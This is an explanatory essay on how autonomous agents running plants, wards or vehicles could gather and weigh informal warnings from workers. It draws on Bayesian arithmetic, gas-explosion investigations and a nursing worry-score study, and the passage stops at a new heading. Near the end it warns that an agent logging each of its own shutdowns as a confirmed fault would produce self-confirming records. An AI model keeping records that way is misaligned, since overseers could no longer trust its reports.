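# How autonomous agents should ask for, weigh and act on informal warnings from people on site

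## What an informal report is, and the arithmetic of warnings

An informal report is a warning given in ordinary words or gestures rather than through an alarm or standard form. For example, a technician might mention a strange smell, or a nurse might say that a patient isn't right. On some sites, the one in charge is now an agent, an AI system that monitors a site or process and can act on it without approval for each step. The agent has to decide how much weight to give a vague warning when its instruments show nothing unusual.

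Suppose an agent runs the cooling-water system of a chemical plant. At 3:20 in the morning, an operator on her round radios the agent to say that one of the pumps sounds wrong and that it might be the bearing. The agent checks the pump's flow, discharge pressure, motor current and bearing temperature. All four are the same as yesterday, and no alarm has sounded for a week.

In this invented case, the operator is the reporter, the person on site who says that something seems wrong. Her message contains three kinds of content, and an agent should handle each kind differently.

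The noise is a sensory cue, something a person sees, hears, smells or feels. Other people can check it. A colleague can go and listen. The operator can hold her radio to the casing so the agent gets a recording, and she can say whether the noise is a whine or a rattle and when it began.

Her dislike of it is a hunch, a feeling she cannot yet explain that something is wrong. Nobody can inspect a hunch, but an agent can ask what prompted it, which may reveal a cue she hadn't mentioned, and can consider how often her hunches have been right before.

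The bearing is a proposed explanation, and it is the part of the message most likely to mislead an agent because it is the easiest to check. An agent that treats the whole message as a claim about the bearing will see that the normal bearing temperature weakens the claim, and will close the matter with the noise still unexplained. The operator could be right about the noise even if the bearing is fine. The pump might be in the early stages of cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse in the water with a sound like gravel, or a coupling might have worked loose. An agent does better to log and test the cue, the hunch and the explanation separately.

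Gestures are harder to break down this way. A road worker who holds up a flat hand in front of a driverless car gives an instruction without a reason, so the software has no cue or explanation to assess.

### Why people on site can know things the agent does not

Instruments measure what a designer expected to matter, where someone installed them. A thermometer on a bearing housing measures temperature at one spot. A person walking past can notice the smell of hot insulation, a tremor in the walkway or a puddle that wasn't there on the last round, even if no designer anticipated them.

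Hospitals show the same gap. Many use an early warning score, a number computed from a patient's vital signs that triggers a review when it passes a threshold. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2, the standard score for adults across NHS England, leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is frail or has not touched lunch. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* proposes that other bedside observations may show the need to escalate care better than changes in vital signs do. It draws on 6,480 calls to a rapid response team (specialists called urgently to patients who may be deteriorating) at a 450-bed hospital in California. However, the hospital required staff to call the team whenever a patient showed two or more of eight listed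 bedside signs. Many patients will have entered the sample because of what staff saw, which biases the comparison towards bedside signs.

An operator's familiarity with a pump is another advantage. Engineers set alarm limits wide enough to cover every normal way of running a pump, while the operator knows how this one sounds on this duty at this time of year. An agent with five years of data can learn what is normal for anything the instruments record at least as well as she can, and probably better, so her advantage is limited to what nobody records. Even there she can miss things, because someone who has stood in the pump house for an hour may no longer notice a smell that is obvious to a visitor at the door.

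People on site also see what other people are doing. They might notice that a contractor has parked a van across a vent, that a cleaner has hosed down a junction box, or that the fitter who was supposed to reopen a valve went home early. Some of this reaches a work log hours later, and some never does. An agent that knows the process only through its sensors will detect at most the consequences, not the cause.

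### Where agents already run processes beside people

Such arrangements are already in use, and they give the software varying amounts of freedom. Yokogawa (2025), an automation company, reports that several coordinated AI agents it built directly control the unit that removes acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and that initial results include a large drop in manual intervention by operators. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi, where control-room agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. That account comes from the vendor, and a proof of concept is not yet routine operation. Hospitals give the software less freedom. In the 11 hospitals covered by Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health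 and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, it recalculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts the rapid response team by itself, but the team examines the patient and decides on treatment. Driverless cars have the most freedom and operate on the largest scale. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company had let its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 American operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It paused all freeway rides in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California to intervene (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

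An agent can work near people without hearing from them. Hubbard found that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, and on those miles anyone who notices a problem is outside the car. Honeywell offers its platform partly to make up for the retirement of experienced operators, and promises that newer staff will run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. But a veteran's memory of how a pump should sound was never in the control system, and newer staff don't have it either. The hospital software in the Rutgers Health account uses nursing assessments, but only those already in the electronic record, so a worry that a nurse hasn't charted doesn't affect the score.

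*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes how this can go wrong on a ward. Its nurse, Susan, is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates what nurses describe but doesn't show how common it is. She goes into Room 403 to check on a patient, and an alert sends her to Room 412 instead. The alert comes from a virtual nurse, a colleague working remotely whose name and location Susan never knows, and it interrupts whatever she might have noticed for herself. Elsewhere on the ward, an electronic care board can't make out a patient's accented speech, and careful weighing afterwards can't make up for words the system never took in.

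### Counting hits and false alarms

An example with invented numbers can help show how far the agent should believe the operator. Take 10,000 shifts on which all the pump's readings were normal, so that the figures already account for the evidence from the instruments. The pump had a developing fault on 50 of those shifts and no fault on the other 9,950. The operator reported that it sounded wrong on 40 of the 50 faulty shifts and on 199 of the others.

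| | Fault | No fault | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reports | 40 (hits) | 199 (false alarms) | 239 |
| Operator does not report | 10 (misses) | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| All shifts | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

A hit is a report when the problem exists, a miss is a problem that nobody reports, and a false alarm is a report when there is no problem. The base rate is how often the problem occurs in a given period, whether or not anyone reports it. Here it is 50 in 10,000 shifts, or 0.5%. The predictive value is the share of reports that concern a real problem, which is 40 out of 239, or about 17%.

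The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a report is when the problem exists than when it does not. The operator speaks up on 80% of faulty shifts and on 2% of sound ones, so her ratio is 80 divided by 2, or 40.

By most standards she is a good reporter. She catches four out of five faults that the instruments miss, and she raises a false alarm on 2% of the shifts when the pump is sound. Yet 83% of her reports are false alarms, because there are 199 sound shifts for every faulty one. People easily confuse the two percentages because either could be called the "false alarm rate", but the first is a share of sound shifts and the second is a share of reports.

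Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer without the table. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. Write *F* for a fault and *R* for a report:

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\text{not } F \mid R)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \text{not } F)}$$

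The odds of a fault after the report equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. This formula comes from dividing Bayes' rule for a fault by Bayes' rule for no fault. The overall probability of a report appears in both and cancels, so the agent doesn't have to estimate it. For the pump, the odds of a fault before the report are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 40 gives odds of 40 to 199, which is a probability of 40 out of 239, the same 17% as before.

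The formula shows how predictive value changes with the base rate. If the fault occurs on only 5 shifts in 10,000, the same operator, hearing just as well, gets 4 hits and about 200 false alarms, and her predictive value drops to 2%. If it occurs on 500, she gets 400 hits and 190 false alarms and is right 68% of the time. With a likelihood ratio of 40, a report is more likely true than false only when the base rate is above 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. At the original base rate of 0.5%, she would have to cut her false alarms from 199 to 40, without missing any more faults, to be right half the time. Very few warnings about rare problems are that good, whether from people or machines. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2, which doesn't use hunches, also produces many false positives. A low predictive value is therefore a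 poor reason to rank people below instruments.

It is also a poor reason for doing nothing. The operator's report raises the chance of a fault from 0.5% to 17%, more than thirtyfold. If a fitter needs twenty minutes to walk over and listen, following up all 239 reports takes about 80 hours, or two hours for each fault found. Most plants would gladly accept that, but would refuse to shut down the unit after every report, which would mean six shutdowns for each fault.

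The Rutgers Health hospitals also seem to have benefited from answering more warnings, without a matching rise in the most drastic response. After they introduced automatic alerts, rapid response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, so the extra visits may have helped, even though many might look like false alarms if judged by transfers alone. The study compared results before and after the change, and staff training arrived together with the software, so the researchers credit the whole package.

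The absence of a report is also evidence. On the 9,761 shifts without one, the chance of a fault falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%. This holds only if the operator was there, walked past the pump and would have spoken up about a problem. An agent should not be reassured by a night without reports if nobody did the rounds.

Real sites seldom have the full table. Somebody usually follows up a report, so hits and false alarms can be counted, but a miss goes unnoticed until the pump fails or an inspector happens to open it. A site that counts only its reports can work out their predictive value but not their likelihood ratio. Each ratio also applies only to a particular claim. The 40 in the example is for "sounds wrong" as a sign of any fault in the pump, and the operator's guess about the bearing would need its own ratio. Research on nurses' worry provides some real accuracy figures. A second report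 from a colleague multiplies the odds again only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

Bayes' rule applies to people and machines alike, but likelihood ratios measured in human teams may not apply as well to agents, because they depend on who is speaking and who is listening. An operator might not tell an agent something she would mention to a colleague, or she might tell it more because no one will think her foolish. An agent can use the figures from human teams as a first guess and replace them as it builds up its own records.

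Much of an agent's work with informal reports is improving these numbers. It can ask people what they notice, which turns misses into hits. It can also ask for details, since a rattle that began after Tuesday's filter change probably separates failing pumps from sound ones better than "sounds wrong" does. It then has to weigh the report against its instruments and act, often while a fault is still less likely than not. It may need to take a protective action, a step that lowers possible harm before the cause is known, such as clearing an area or pausing a process. It also has to keep people reporting even though most of their reports come to nothing. Its owners have to test whether it does these things when a real operator calls on the radio.

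## Where workers' warnings failed in accident investigations

The operator in the pump example could radio an agent that was listening. Most warnings have to get through more steps. Someone has to mention what they noticed to a person who can act on it or will pass it on. That person may have to connect it with what others have said. Then somebody has to believe the warning and act in time. Accident investigators, such as those at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates gas pipeline, plane and train accidents in the United States, interview survivors and compare their accounts with camera footage. Their reports often show at which step a warning failed.

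Most of the cases here are gas leaks. Natural gas has no smell of its own. US regulations require utilities to add a strong-smelling chemical to it because the safety system relies partly on people noticing leaks by smell.

### The chocolate factory in West Reading

R.M. Palmer made chocolate novelties in two brick buildings in West Reading, Pennsylvania, on either side of an alley called Cherry Street. At 4:55 p.m. on 24 March 2023, the smaller one, Building 2, exploded, killing seven employees and injuring ten people. The NTSB's *UGI Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Explosion and Fire* (2025) traced the gas to a cracked plastic fitting under the alley. The gas seeped into the basement of Building 2 and reached Building 1 through the conduits that carried liquid chocolate under the alley. Neither building had a gas alarm.

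About 65 people were working in Building 1. Several in third- and fourth-floor production areas facing the alley told the shift supervisor about a gas odour between 4:20 and 4:46, times they later estimated from when they usually took their break. The supervisor told investigators that she had not smelled gas herself. Some employees recalled her saying that they could go home early, but they stayed because they feared that leaving would count against their attendance.

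A custodian in the same building smelled gas a little after 4:30. He remembered telling the receptionist and his supervisor, and asking the supervisor whether she was going to leave. She said no and thanked him for letting her know, and he walked out on his own. The receptionist did not confirm his account, but a camera recorded the two of them talking at 4:49 while he motioned to his head and face. At 4:42, the receptionist had taken a call from an employee who had left for the day and was calling from her car about a peculiar smell outside, between the buildings, that she couldn't identify.

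In Building 2, seven production employees were cleaning and changing over equipment. By about 4:30 some of them were complaining of a gas smell. An assistant technician and his team leader went there and smelled it too. It was strong enough to hurt the assistant's eyes, and he left the building at 4:43. The lead mechanic came in at 4:42 and went out again at 4:44 to learn more. One of the production employees, a packer, remembered him saying there was a very strong gas smell in both Building 1 and Building 2. She and four colleagues stayed inside. She understood the rule was to stay at their workstations until a supervisor told them what to do.

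By 4:47 the mechanic and the team leader were in the alley, looking at the gas meter. A delivery driver asked the mechanic about an unfamiliar smell, and later recalled him suggesting it was raw sewage or methane. The plant manager joined the mechanic at the meter at 4:53, and a minute later they went into the basement. The human resources director also inspected the meter. At 4:55 she walked in through the front door, apparently sniffing the air, and the building exploded. She, the plant manager, the mechanic and four production employees died.

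### What happened to the reports at Palmer

The witnesses were almost certainly smelling the same thing, but they described it as natural gas, as a strange or peculiar odour, and possibly as sewage. Several employees told investigators that what they knew about gas leaks came from their own homes or their neighbours'. The utility, UGI, had mailed scratch-and-sniff brochures to Building 1 the previous winter, but Palmer's managers could not recall receiving any safety information from it. People who have never learned the smell have no reason to call it gas. Software that searched for the word "gas" would have missed the woman in her car and the truck driver, whose information was useful because they smelled the odour outdoors. An agent needs to record what a person noticed and where, even if the person cannot name it or names it wrongly.

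The reports also went to different people. The shift supervisor heard from the upper floors, the receptionist from the car park, and the mechanic from Building 2. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a dangerous leak occurs on one afternoon in 10,000, and somebody is 50 times more likely to mention an odd smell when there is a leak than when there isn't. One mention raises the chance of a leak from 0.01% to 0.5%, and a busy supervisor might well not act on that. Someone who hears two independent mentions should put the chance at 20%, and someone who hears three should put it at 93%, but if the three mentions go to three different people, each of them has grounds for only 0.5%.

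Real reports are seldom fully independent. Two packers at the same bench would both smell a blocked drain, so the second complaint adds little to the first. The Palmer reports were strong together because they came from places far apart. A blocked drain is unlikely to smell on the fourth floor of one building, on the first floor of another and in the alley between them, all within half an hour. An agent that collects reports should therefore ask where each person was standing, and give more weight to a second report from somewhere else than to one from the same room.

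An agent could combine reports much better than the people at Palmer did, provided that people tell it what they notice. If everyone had called one number, most of these observations would have been on a single list by about 4:45. But a worker who smells something usually tells whoever is nearest, and if nobody calls the agent, it will have no more information than the receptionist did.

Better pooling of what people knew might still not have saved them. If the packer's memory is right, the lead mechanic knew by 4:44 that both buildings smelled strongly of gas. That was the most important information, and he took it seriously and went to look for the leak. The NTSB blames the lack of any procedure for gas. Palmer's emergency manual listed the utility's phone number and the location of the gas shutoff, but not when to use either. Its crisis plan covered floods and civil unrest but left out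 gas leaks.

Palmer's managers had considered a leak unlikely to be serious because the two buildings used little gas, and they expected people to have time to react. This was a poor way to estimate the base rate, because the gas came from the utility's side of the meter, through an old fitting still connected to the main at full pressure. The amount that could leak did not depend on how much Palmer used. An agent can make the same mistake if it bases its prior probabilities on the equipment it controls and ignores nearby equipment that it doesn't control.

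At least 13 minutes passed between the first reports of gas in Building 2 and the explosion, but nobody pulled the fire alarm. Records of past drills showed that people could evacuate in about five minutes.

The strongest evidence of disbelief in the Palmer case is that a supervisor smelled no gas, and even that is weak. Gas that rises through conduits and gaps can be strong along one wall and absent across the room, so one person's failure to smell it should hardly count against several people who did. An agent without a gas sensor can never detect gas by smell, so it should give no weight to the fact that it detected none.

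Her reported offer to let people go home early may have been an attempt at caution, but it left each employee to choose between a possible danger and a known penalty under the attendance policy. Palmer's chief executive later told investigators that employees had the power to evacuate for safety reasons. Some of them evidently didn't know this or didn't believe it. The employees had already spoken up, unlike the silent workers researchers have studied in other workplaces, but they had no instruction to leave. The NTSB argues that a gas alarm would have given them one, because everyone knew from fire drills what an alarm meant, and would have reassured those who were worried about their jobs. An agent that only tells people they may leave would repeat the supervisor's mistake. If its owners have given it the authority, it can sound the evacuation alarm and mark everyone's absence as excused.

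A warning had also failed two years earlier, in February 2021. A UGI crew found gas in the basement of Building 2 and dug up the alley to replace the connection. One crew member recalled a Palmer employee coming over and mentioning a steam pipe nearby. The crew did not look for the pipe or tell the UGI staff who assess threats to the network, and UGI had never trained them to. The steam pipe later cracked and heated the ground around the old fitting, which the crew had capped and left attached to the main. The heat eventually caused the fitting to fail. The NTSB concluded that UGI could have identified the threat if it had trained crews to report heat sources.

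The employee's remark would matter to someone else later, although it described no emergency and gave nobody a reason to leave the building at the time. Conversations beside a hole in the road rarely reach an engineering database. An agent could also help here by storing such remarks in the records for the equipment concerned, even when nothing needs doing that day.

### Bristol, where everyone believed the report

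The explosion at the Bristol Health & Rehab Center, a 174-bed nursing home near Philadelphia, followed a correct warning to the right organisation. WHYY's *NTSB report reveals new details about nursing home explosion in Bucks County* describes the events, based on the NTSB's preliminary findings. At about 11 a.m. on 23 December 2025, the home's maintenance director contacted the gas utility, PECO, about an odour in the basement boiler room and a first-floor hallway. A technician arrived at 11:50, found a leak on a valve at the meter and called for help with the repair. A second technician arrived at about 1:20 p.m. The building exploded at about 2:15 with some 180 people inside. Two residents and a nurse died, and 20 other people were injured.

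For almost two and a half hours, there was no doubt about the leak, because a trained person had confirmed it. The remaining decisions were how to stop the gas and whether to keep people in the building during the attempt. PECO's parent company did not shut off the supply until 3:50, more than an hour and a half after the explosion.

The NTSB released 3,000 pages of records on 12 November 2026, without assigning blame. *Peco made series of blunders ahead of Bristol nursing home gas explosion* (Marin, Laker and Purcell, 2026) draws on them to explain part of the delay. PECO had a bad address in its system, and its technicians had to hunt for the gas lines when they arrived. The leaking valve dated from 1943, and the technician handling it had never seen one like it or been trained on it. *PECO technicians made mistakes, forged report after Bristol nursing home explosion* (CBS News, 2026) reports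 that investigators also found that a technician forgot to run a standard leak test.

Marin and colleagues also report that PECO had repaired the same meter for a high-priority leak only two months earlier. That history should have changed how people treated the new call. A smell of gas near equipment that leaked in October is more likely to be a real leak than the same smell in a building with no record of trouble, and the last repair may not have held. An agent with access to the maintenance log could bring up that history as soon as the call came in. It would handle the address less well, because if it relied on a faulty record, it would send people to the wrong place faster.

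The smell also spread. Shortly before the explosion, staff could detect it on the second floor as well as in the basement and on the first. A ticketing system handles this kind of information badly, because once the log shows a leak with a technician on site, a new complaint about the smell looks like a duplicate. But someone who smells gas on a floor where there was none an hour ago is reporting that the problem is getting worse. An agent should keep taking reports after somebody has found the cause, and compare them with earlier ones for signs that the hazard is growing.

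A lawsuit accuses both PECO and the company that ran the home of failing to evacuate residents, staff and visitors, according to WHYY's *Lawsuit claims Bristol Township explosion could’ve been prevented*. The comparison with Palmer is not entirely fair, because moving frail people out of a nursing home in December is much harder than sending factory workers into a car park, and carries its own risks. But the danger at Bristol was no longer in doubt. Nobody ordered an evacuation at Palmer, even though it would have been easy. At Bristol, where evacuation was harder, the presence of a technician may have made it seem unnecessary.

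A utility can also lose a report after receiving it. WCBM's *NTSB says BGE agent drank before shift and fell asleep* (2026) reports that neighbours in Bel Air, Maryland, complained to the utility BGE about strong gas odours ten hours before an explosion that killed two people in August 2024. Its headline describes an employee asleep while emergency calls came in. In a statement that appears in WMAR's *Two deaths in Bel Air gas explosion were preventable, NTSB report shows*, BGE acknowledged that several parts of the company had not properly communicated or acted on information about a suspected leak. Unlike Palmer, BGE had procedures for this, but its staff did not follow them. Software can also lose a report by putting it in a queue that nobody reads and counting it as delivered. An agent that passes on a warning should check that a person has accepted it, and try someone else if nobody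 has.

### People who went to look for the source

Three of the people who died at Palmer were trying to find the leak. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants and other industrial sites, has described similar searches in two other cases.

At Didion Milling, a corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, workers smelled smoke late on 31 May 2017 and searched the mill for the source. They were inspecting a milling machine when fire burst from its air intake. Corn dust explosions then spread through the mill's buildings and killed five workers.

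At Watson Grinding, a coating and machining company in Houston, propylene, a flammable gas, leaked overnight inside a building whose gas detection system was not working. Workers who arrived before dawn on 24 January 2020 noticed the smell. The gas ignited, apparently when one of them went in and switched on the lights. The explosion killed two workers, and a man who lived nearby died later.

These people took the warning more seriously than colleagues who carried on working, and searching for the source brought them close to the hazard. Searching is a natural response for anyone whose job is to fix things. A mechanic who smells gas wants to find the leaking joint, and a miller who smells smoke wants to find the machine it is coming from. People disagree about whether workers should check first or leave first, and the NTSB has criticised Palmer's new procedure for encouraging employees to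 judge an odour before they evacuate.

An agent faces a version of this problem that these investigators did not have to consider. It cannot walk into a basement, so the obvious way for it to check a report is to ask the person who made it to go back and look. This puts the agent at no risk but could kill the reporter. To learn more about a possible gas leak or fire, an agent should ask what the person has already noticed, and get any further evidence from instruments or people with protective equipment.

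Watson Grinding also shows that the lack of an alarm from a broken gas detector is not evidence of safety. Before an agent weighs the lack of an alarm against a worker's report of a smell, it should find out when the detector last gave a reading that proved it was working.

### A warning that people heeded

*NTSB releases final report on Hutchinson gas leak, building explosion* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the response to a reported smell of gas in Hutchinson, Kansas, on 22 February 2025. Somebody reported the smell at about 9:26 a.m., and firefighters arrived seven minutes later and searched the area. At 9:47 they confirmed gas near Steffens Auto Parts, about a quarter of a mile from where the caller had smelled it. Their portable gas monitors sounded as soon as they went inside. They left immediately with the only occupant, and the building exploded seconds later, at about 10:05. Nobody was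 hurt. Responders also evacuated about 16 businesses and 51 homes, and the NTSB credited these evacuations and the continued monitoring with reducing the danger to the public.

About 39 minutes passed between the first report and the explosion at Hutchinson, compared with at most 35 at Palmer and more than three hours at Bristol, so time alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. The Hutchinson caller's report reached people whose job was to respond to it. They carried instruments that let them check a vague smell by taking a reading, and they didn't need to discuss what the reading meant. The caller was wrong about the location by a quarter of a mile, or at least didn't know where the gas was collecting, but the report still started a search that found it.

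Luck also played a large part. The firefighters at Hutchinson walked into a building full of gas. If the gas had ignited half a minute earlier, people would have died looking for the source, as they did at Didion and Watson Grinding.

### Hindsight and missing cases

The NTSB has a file on Hutchinson because a building exploded there. If the firefighters had found the leak an hour sooner and the utility had closed a valve, there would have been no investigation and very likely no national record of the call. Successful warnings and false alarms tend to be missing from national records because federal agencies don't investigate them.

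In the four-way count used for the pump, accident reviews draw almost entirely on the cases where there was a fault. They can show that someone gave a warning before a disaster, but not how often people give the same warning when nothing is wrong, so they can't provide a predictive value or a likelihood ratio. These cases alone therefore can't justify evacuating a building whenever someone reports an odd smell. That rule might still be right for gas, because leaving causes little disruption and staying can be fatal, but accident reports don't show how many evacuations it would cause.

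One report at Palmer may well have been a false alarm. The day before the explosion, an employee smelled gas near the boiler house, checked the meter there for leaks and found none. The NTSB did not establish any connection between the smell and the leak under the alley. People at a factory with a gas boiler may notice a whiff of gas now and then, and nobody would have asked the employee about this one if there had been no explosion.

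The Palmer investigation also mentions informal warnings that worked. Before the explosion, UGI had studied leaks from the same type of plastic fitting, some found through odour complaints and others through routine operations and leak surveys. None had led to serious consequences. Because UGI had seen only leaks that did little harm, its risk assessment did not prepare it for one that destroyed a building. A record of successes can therefore be as biased as a collection of disasters, and an agent that learns from its site's own history is exposed to this bias because most sites have never had a major accident.

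Hindsight is a further problem, because people who know how an event ended tend to overrate how predictable it was and remember the cues that fit. After the 2021 repair, a man who delivered chocolate to Palmer every day sometimes saw steam rising from the new patch of asphalt. Anyone who has read the investigation will connect that steam with a cracked steam pipe heating a plastic gas fitting, but a driver passing on a cold morning would just see steam coming out of a street. The 13 minutes also seem generous only in hindsight, since nobody in Building 2 knew that their time was limited.

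Memory and motive also affect the record. Palmer's upper-floor employees could only estimate when they had spoken to the supervisor, and the custodian's and receptionist's accounts don't match. Marin and colleagues report that a PECO technician at Bristol said managers made him fabricate a report in the hours after the explosion. Camera footage settles some of these questions, but not what anyone said. An agent that kept a recording of each report, with the time and the reporter's exact words, would give later investigators better evidence and make it possible to count the reports that came to nothing.

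These cases are therefore good evidence that a warning can fail at a particular step, but poor evidence of how often that happens. They all involve people warning other people. An agent should be able to pass on and combine reports more easily than a receptionist, but nothing in these cases suggests that it would order an evacuation sooner. In the table, "not acted on" means that people accepted there might be a problem but still did not clear the area in time. Several cases fall under that heading. Only one falls under disbelief, and that classification is doubtful. If this pattern holds more widely, making an agent more willing to believe people would solve only a small part of the problem.

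| Point of failure | Case | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Not passed on | Palmer, 2021 | A utility crew heard about a steam pipe near the gas line and did not tell the staff who assess risks |
| Not passed on | Bel Air, 2024 | Neighbours' complaints reached the utility, whose departments failed to communicate and act on them |
| Not pooled | Palmer, 2023, both buildings | The shift supervisor, the receptionist and the lead mechanic each heard separate reports |
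| Not believed (uncertain) | Palmer, 2023, Building 1 | A supervisor who smelled nothing reportedly let people go home but ordered no evacuation |
| Not acted on | Palmer, 2023, Building 2 | Managers looked for the leak while employees waited inside for instructions |
| Not acted on | Bristol, 2025 | A technician confirmed the leak, and people stayed in the building during the attempted repair |
| Not acted on | Didion Milling, 2017 | Workers smelled smoke and searched the mill for its source |
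| Not acted on | Watson Grinding, 2020 | Workers noticed a smell of gas, and one went into the building and switched on the lights |

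## Whose hunches to take seriously: the evidence from nursing

Hospital wards provide some evidence of how often a worried person is right, which accident investigations can't. Every day some patients get worse, nurses warn of it in words as vague as "he isn't right", and within a day or so staff often know whether the nurse was right. Researchers can therefore count the correct warnings and the false alarms, and sometimes also the patients who got worse without a warning.

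### The Worry Factor study

The most complete count comes from the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards with 100 beds to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and to update the rating when it changed. The researchers called this rating the Worry Factor. A 0 or 1 means the nurse doesn't believe the patient is deteriorating, while 2, 3 and 4 stand for increasing worry or certainty. The researchers had considered seven levels, but the nurses found five clearer.

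The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), and the wards returned 93% of the expected forms. At the start of a shift, nurses rated their worry 0 or 1 on 29,891 occasions and 3 or 4 on only 82. During shifts, their worry rose to 2 or more another 1,430 times.

To find out whether the nurses were right, the researchers reviewed every case with a score of 3 or 4, and every case with a score of 2 where the nurse had asked a clinician to come, a total of 492 suspected deteriorations. Three reviewers who had never dealt with the patient, including a physician and an experienced nurse, read the records without seeing the score. They judged whether the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician at the bedside. At least two of the three said yes in 380 cases (77%), though nearly a third of those were two-to-one votes. The researchers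 had expected physicians to be harder on nurses' alarms than fellow nurses were, but physicians and nurses dissented about equally often.

The 77% is a predictive value, far higher than the 17% for the invented pump operator. It applies to the broad claim that the patient is getting worse and a doctor should look. For the narrower claim that the patient would go to intensive care within 24 hours, the study gives a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone. Few patients scored a 4, and the margin of error on the 40.4 runs from 27 to 60. The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives the 40.4 for scores of 3 or more.

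The paper's absolute risks are harder to use than its ratios. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the baseline risk of a transfer to intensive care at 0.15% per patient-day, but the 76 transfers they count over 31,159 eight-hour shifts work out to about 0.7% per patient-day. An agent that uses the ratios should take its base rate from the wards where it works.

An agent should also be careful about applying these ratios to warnings collected in other ways. These nurses had to give every patient a number on every shift, whereas an agent that waits for someone to speak up will hear from a different mix of people about a different mix of patients. The forms also went into a tray at the desk, and the doctors never saw them. If a 3 had automatically brought a doctor, some nurses might have written 3 to get one, and others might have written 2 to avoid a fuss.

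The nurses had also seen the vital signs, so their worry was partly based on the same readings an agent would have. Romero-Brufau and colleagues can't separate the nurses' intuition from their analysis of the chart, but they point out that the worry scores predicted transfers to intensive care better than most published early warning scores do. If someone picks at random one patient who went to intensive care and one who did not, the first will have the higher worry score at least 92% of the time, counting ties as half. The nurses probably added some information beyond the vital signs, but the study doesn't show how much.

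### What a year of experience is worth

Reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations suspected by nurses with less than a year of experience, and 79% of those suspected by everyone else. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The test also treated each case as independent, and new nurses supplied only 7% of the observations, so a few beginners who were unusually quick to suspect deterioration, or unusually accurate, could have changed the 68% considerably.

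Even taken at face value, the gap between new and experienced nurses is small. Newcomers' serious worries were right about two times in three, so an agent that ignored them would lose about two correct warnings for every false alarm it avoided. Inexperience might justify giving a beginner's warning somewhat less weight, but not handling it by a different procedure.

For 611 patient-shifts in the study, a charge nurse, the experienced nurse who oversees a ward, also scored the patient separately. The two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating, but high scores were so rare that two nurses who each flagged 2% of patients at random would agree about 96% of the time. On the full five-level scale, the two scores matched 70% of the time, compared with about 63% expected by chance if those patients resembled the rest. Nurses may well be noticing different things, or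 some of their scores may be noise. In either case, an agent shouldn't dismiss one nurse's worry because another nurse isn't worried.

### When a warning helps to cause what it predicts

The main weakness of the likelihood ratios is that the worried nurse influences the decision to transfer a patient to intensive care. She calls a clinician and says she is worried, and the patient is transferred. The study counts this as a correct prediction, even if the patient would have recovered on the ward had she said nothing.

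An invented example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose a nurse worries at random about 100 of 1,000 equally ill patients, and clinicians transfer 10% of the patients she calls about and 1% of the others. There will be 10 transfers among her 100 patients and 9 among the remaining 900. She was worried about 10 of the 19 patients who were transferred (53%) and 90 of the 981 who were not (9%), so her likelihood ratio is nearly 6 even though her worries were random.

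How much this happened at the Mayo Clinic depends on what followed the nurses' calls. The forms recorded what followed each time a nurse's worry rose during a shift.

| Worry rose to | Times | Nurse called a clinician | Clinician came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,025 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 313 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 92 | 98% | 43% |

The nurses almost always called, so their worry could itself have led to transfers. But even at the highest level of worry, a clinician came less than half the time. A call evidently wasn't enough by itself to get a patient moved to intensive care, and a ratio of 17.8 would be hard to explain by the calls alone. The reviewers' 77% is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on a transfer, although they read the record afterwards and could see how things had turned out.

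The low attendance matters in itself. Clinicians may have settled some of the calls by phone, but the reviewers thought most of the suspected deteriorations deserved a visit from a physician. As at Bristol, a warning could reach the right person without leading to the right action. An agent that records a nurse's worry perfectly and then pages the same busy resident may do no better.

The circularity is worse for an agent, because it both hears the report and decides what to do. If it shuts down a pump whenever the operator dislikes the sound, and logs each shutdown as a confirmed fault, its records will show that she is always right. To check her warnings, it needs an outcome that doesn't depend on its own decision, such as what the fitter found on opening the pump.

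### Calls made on worry alone

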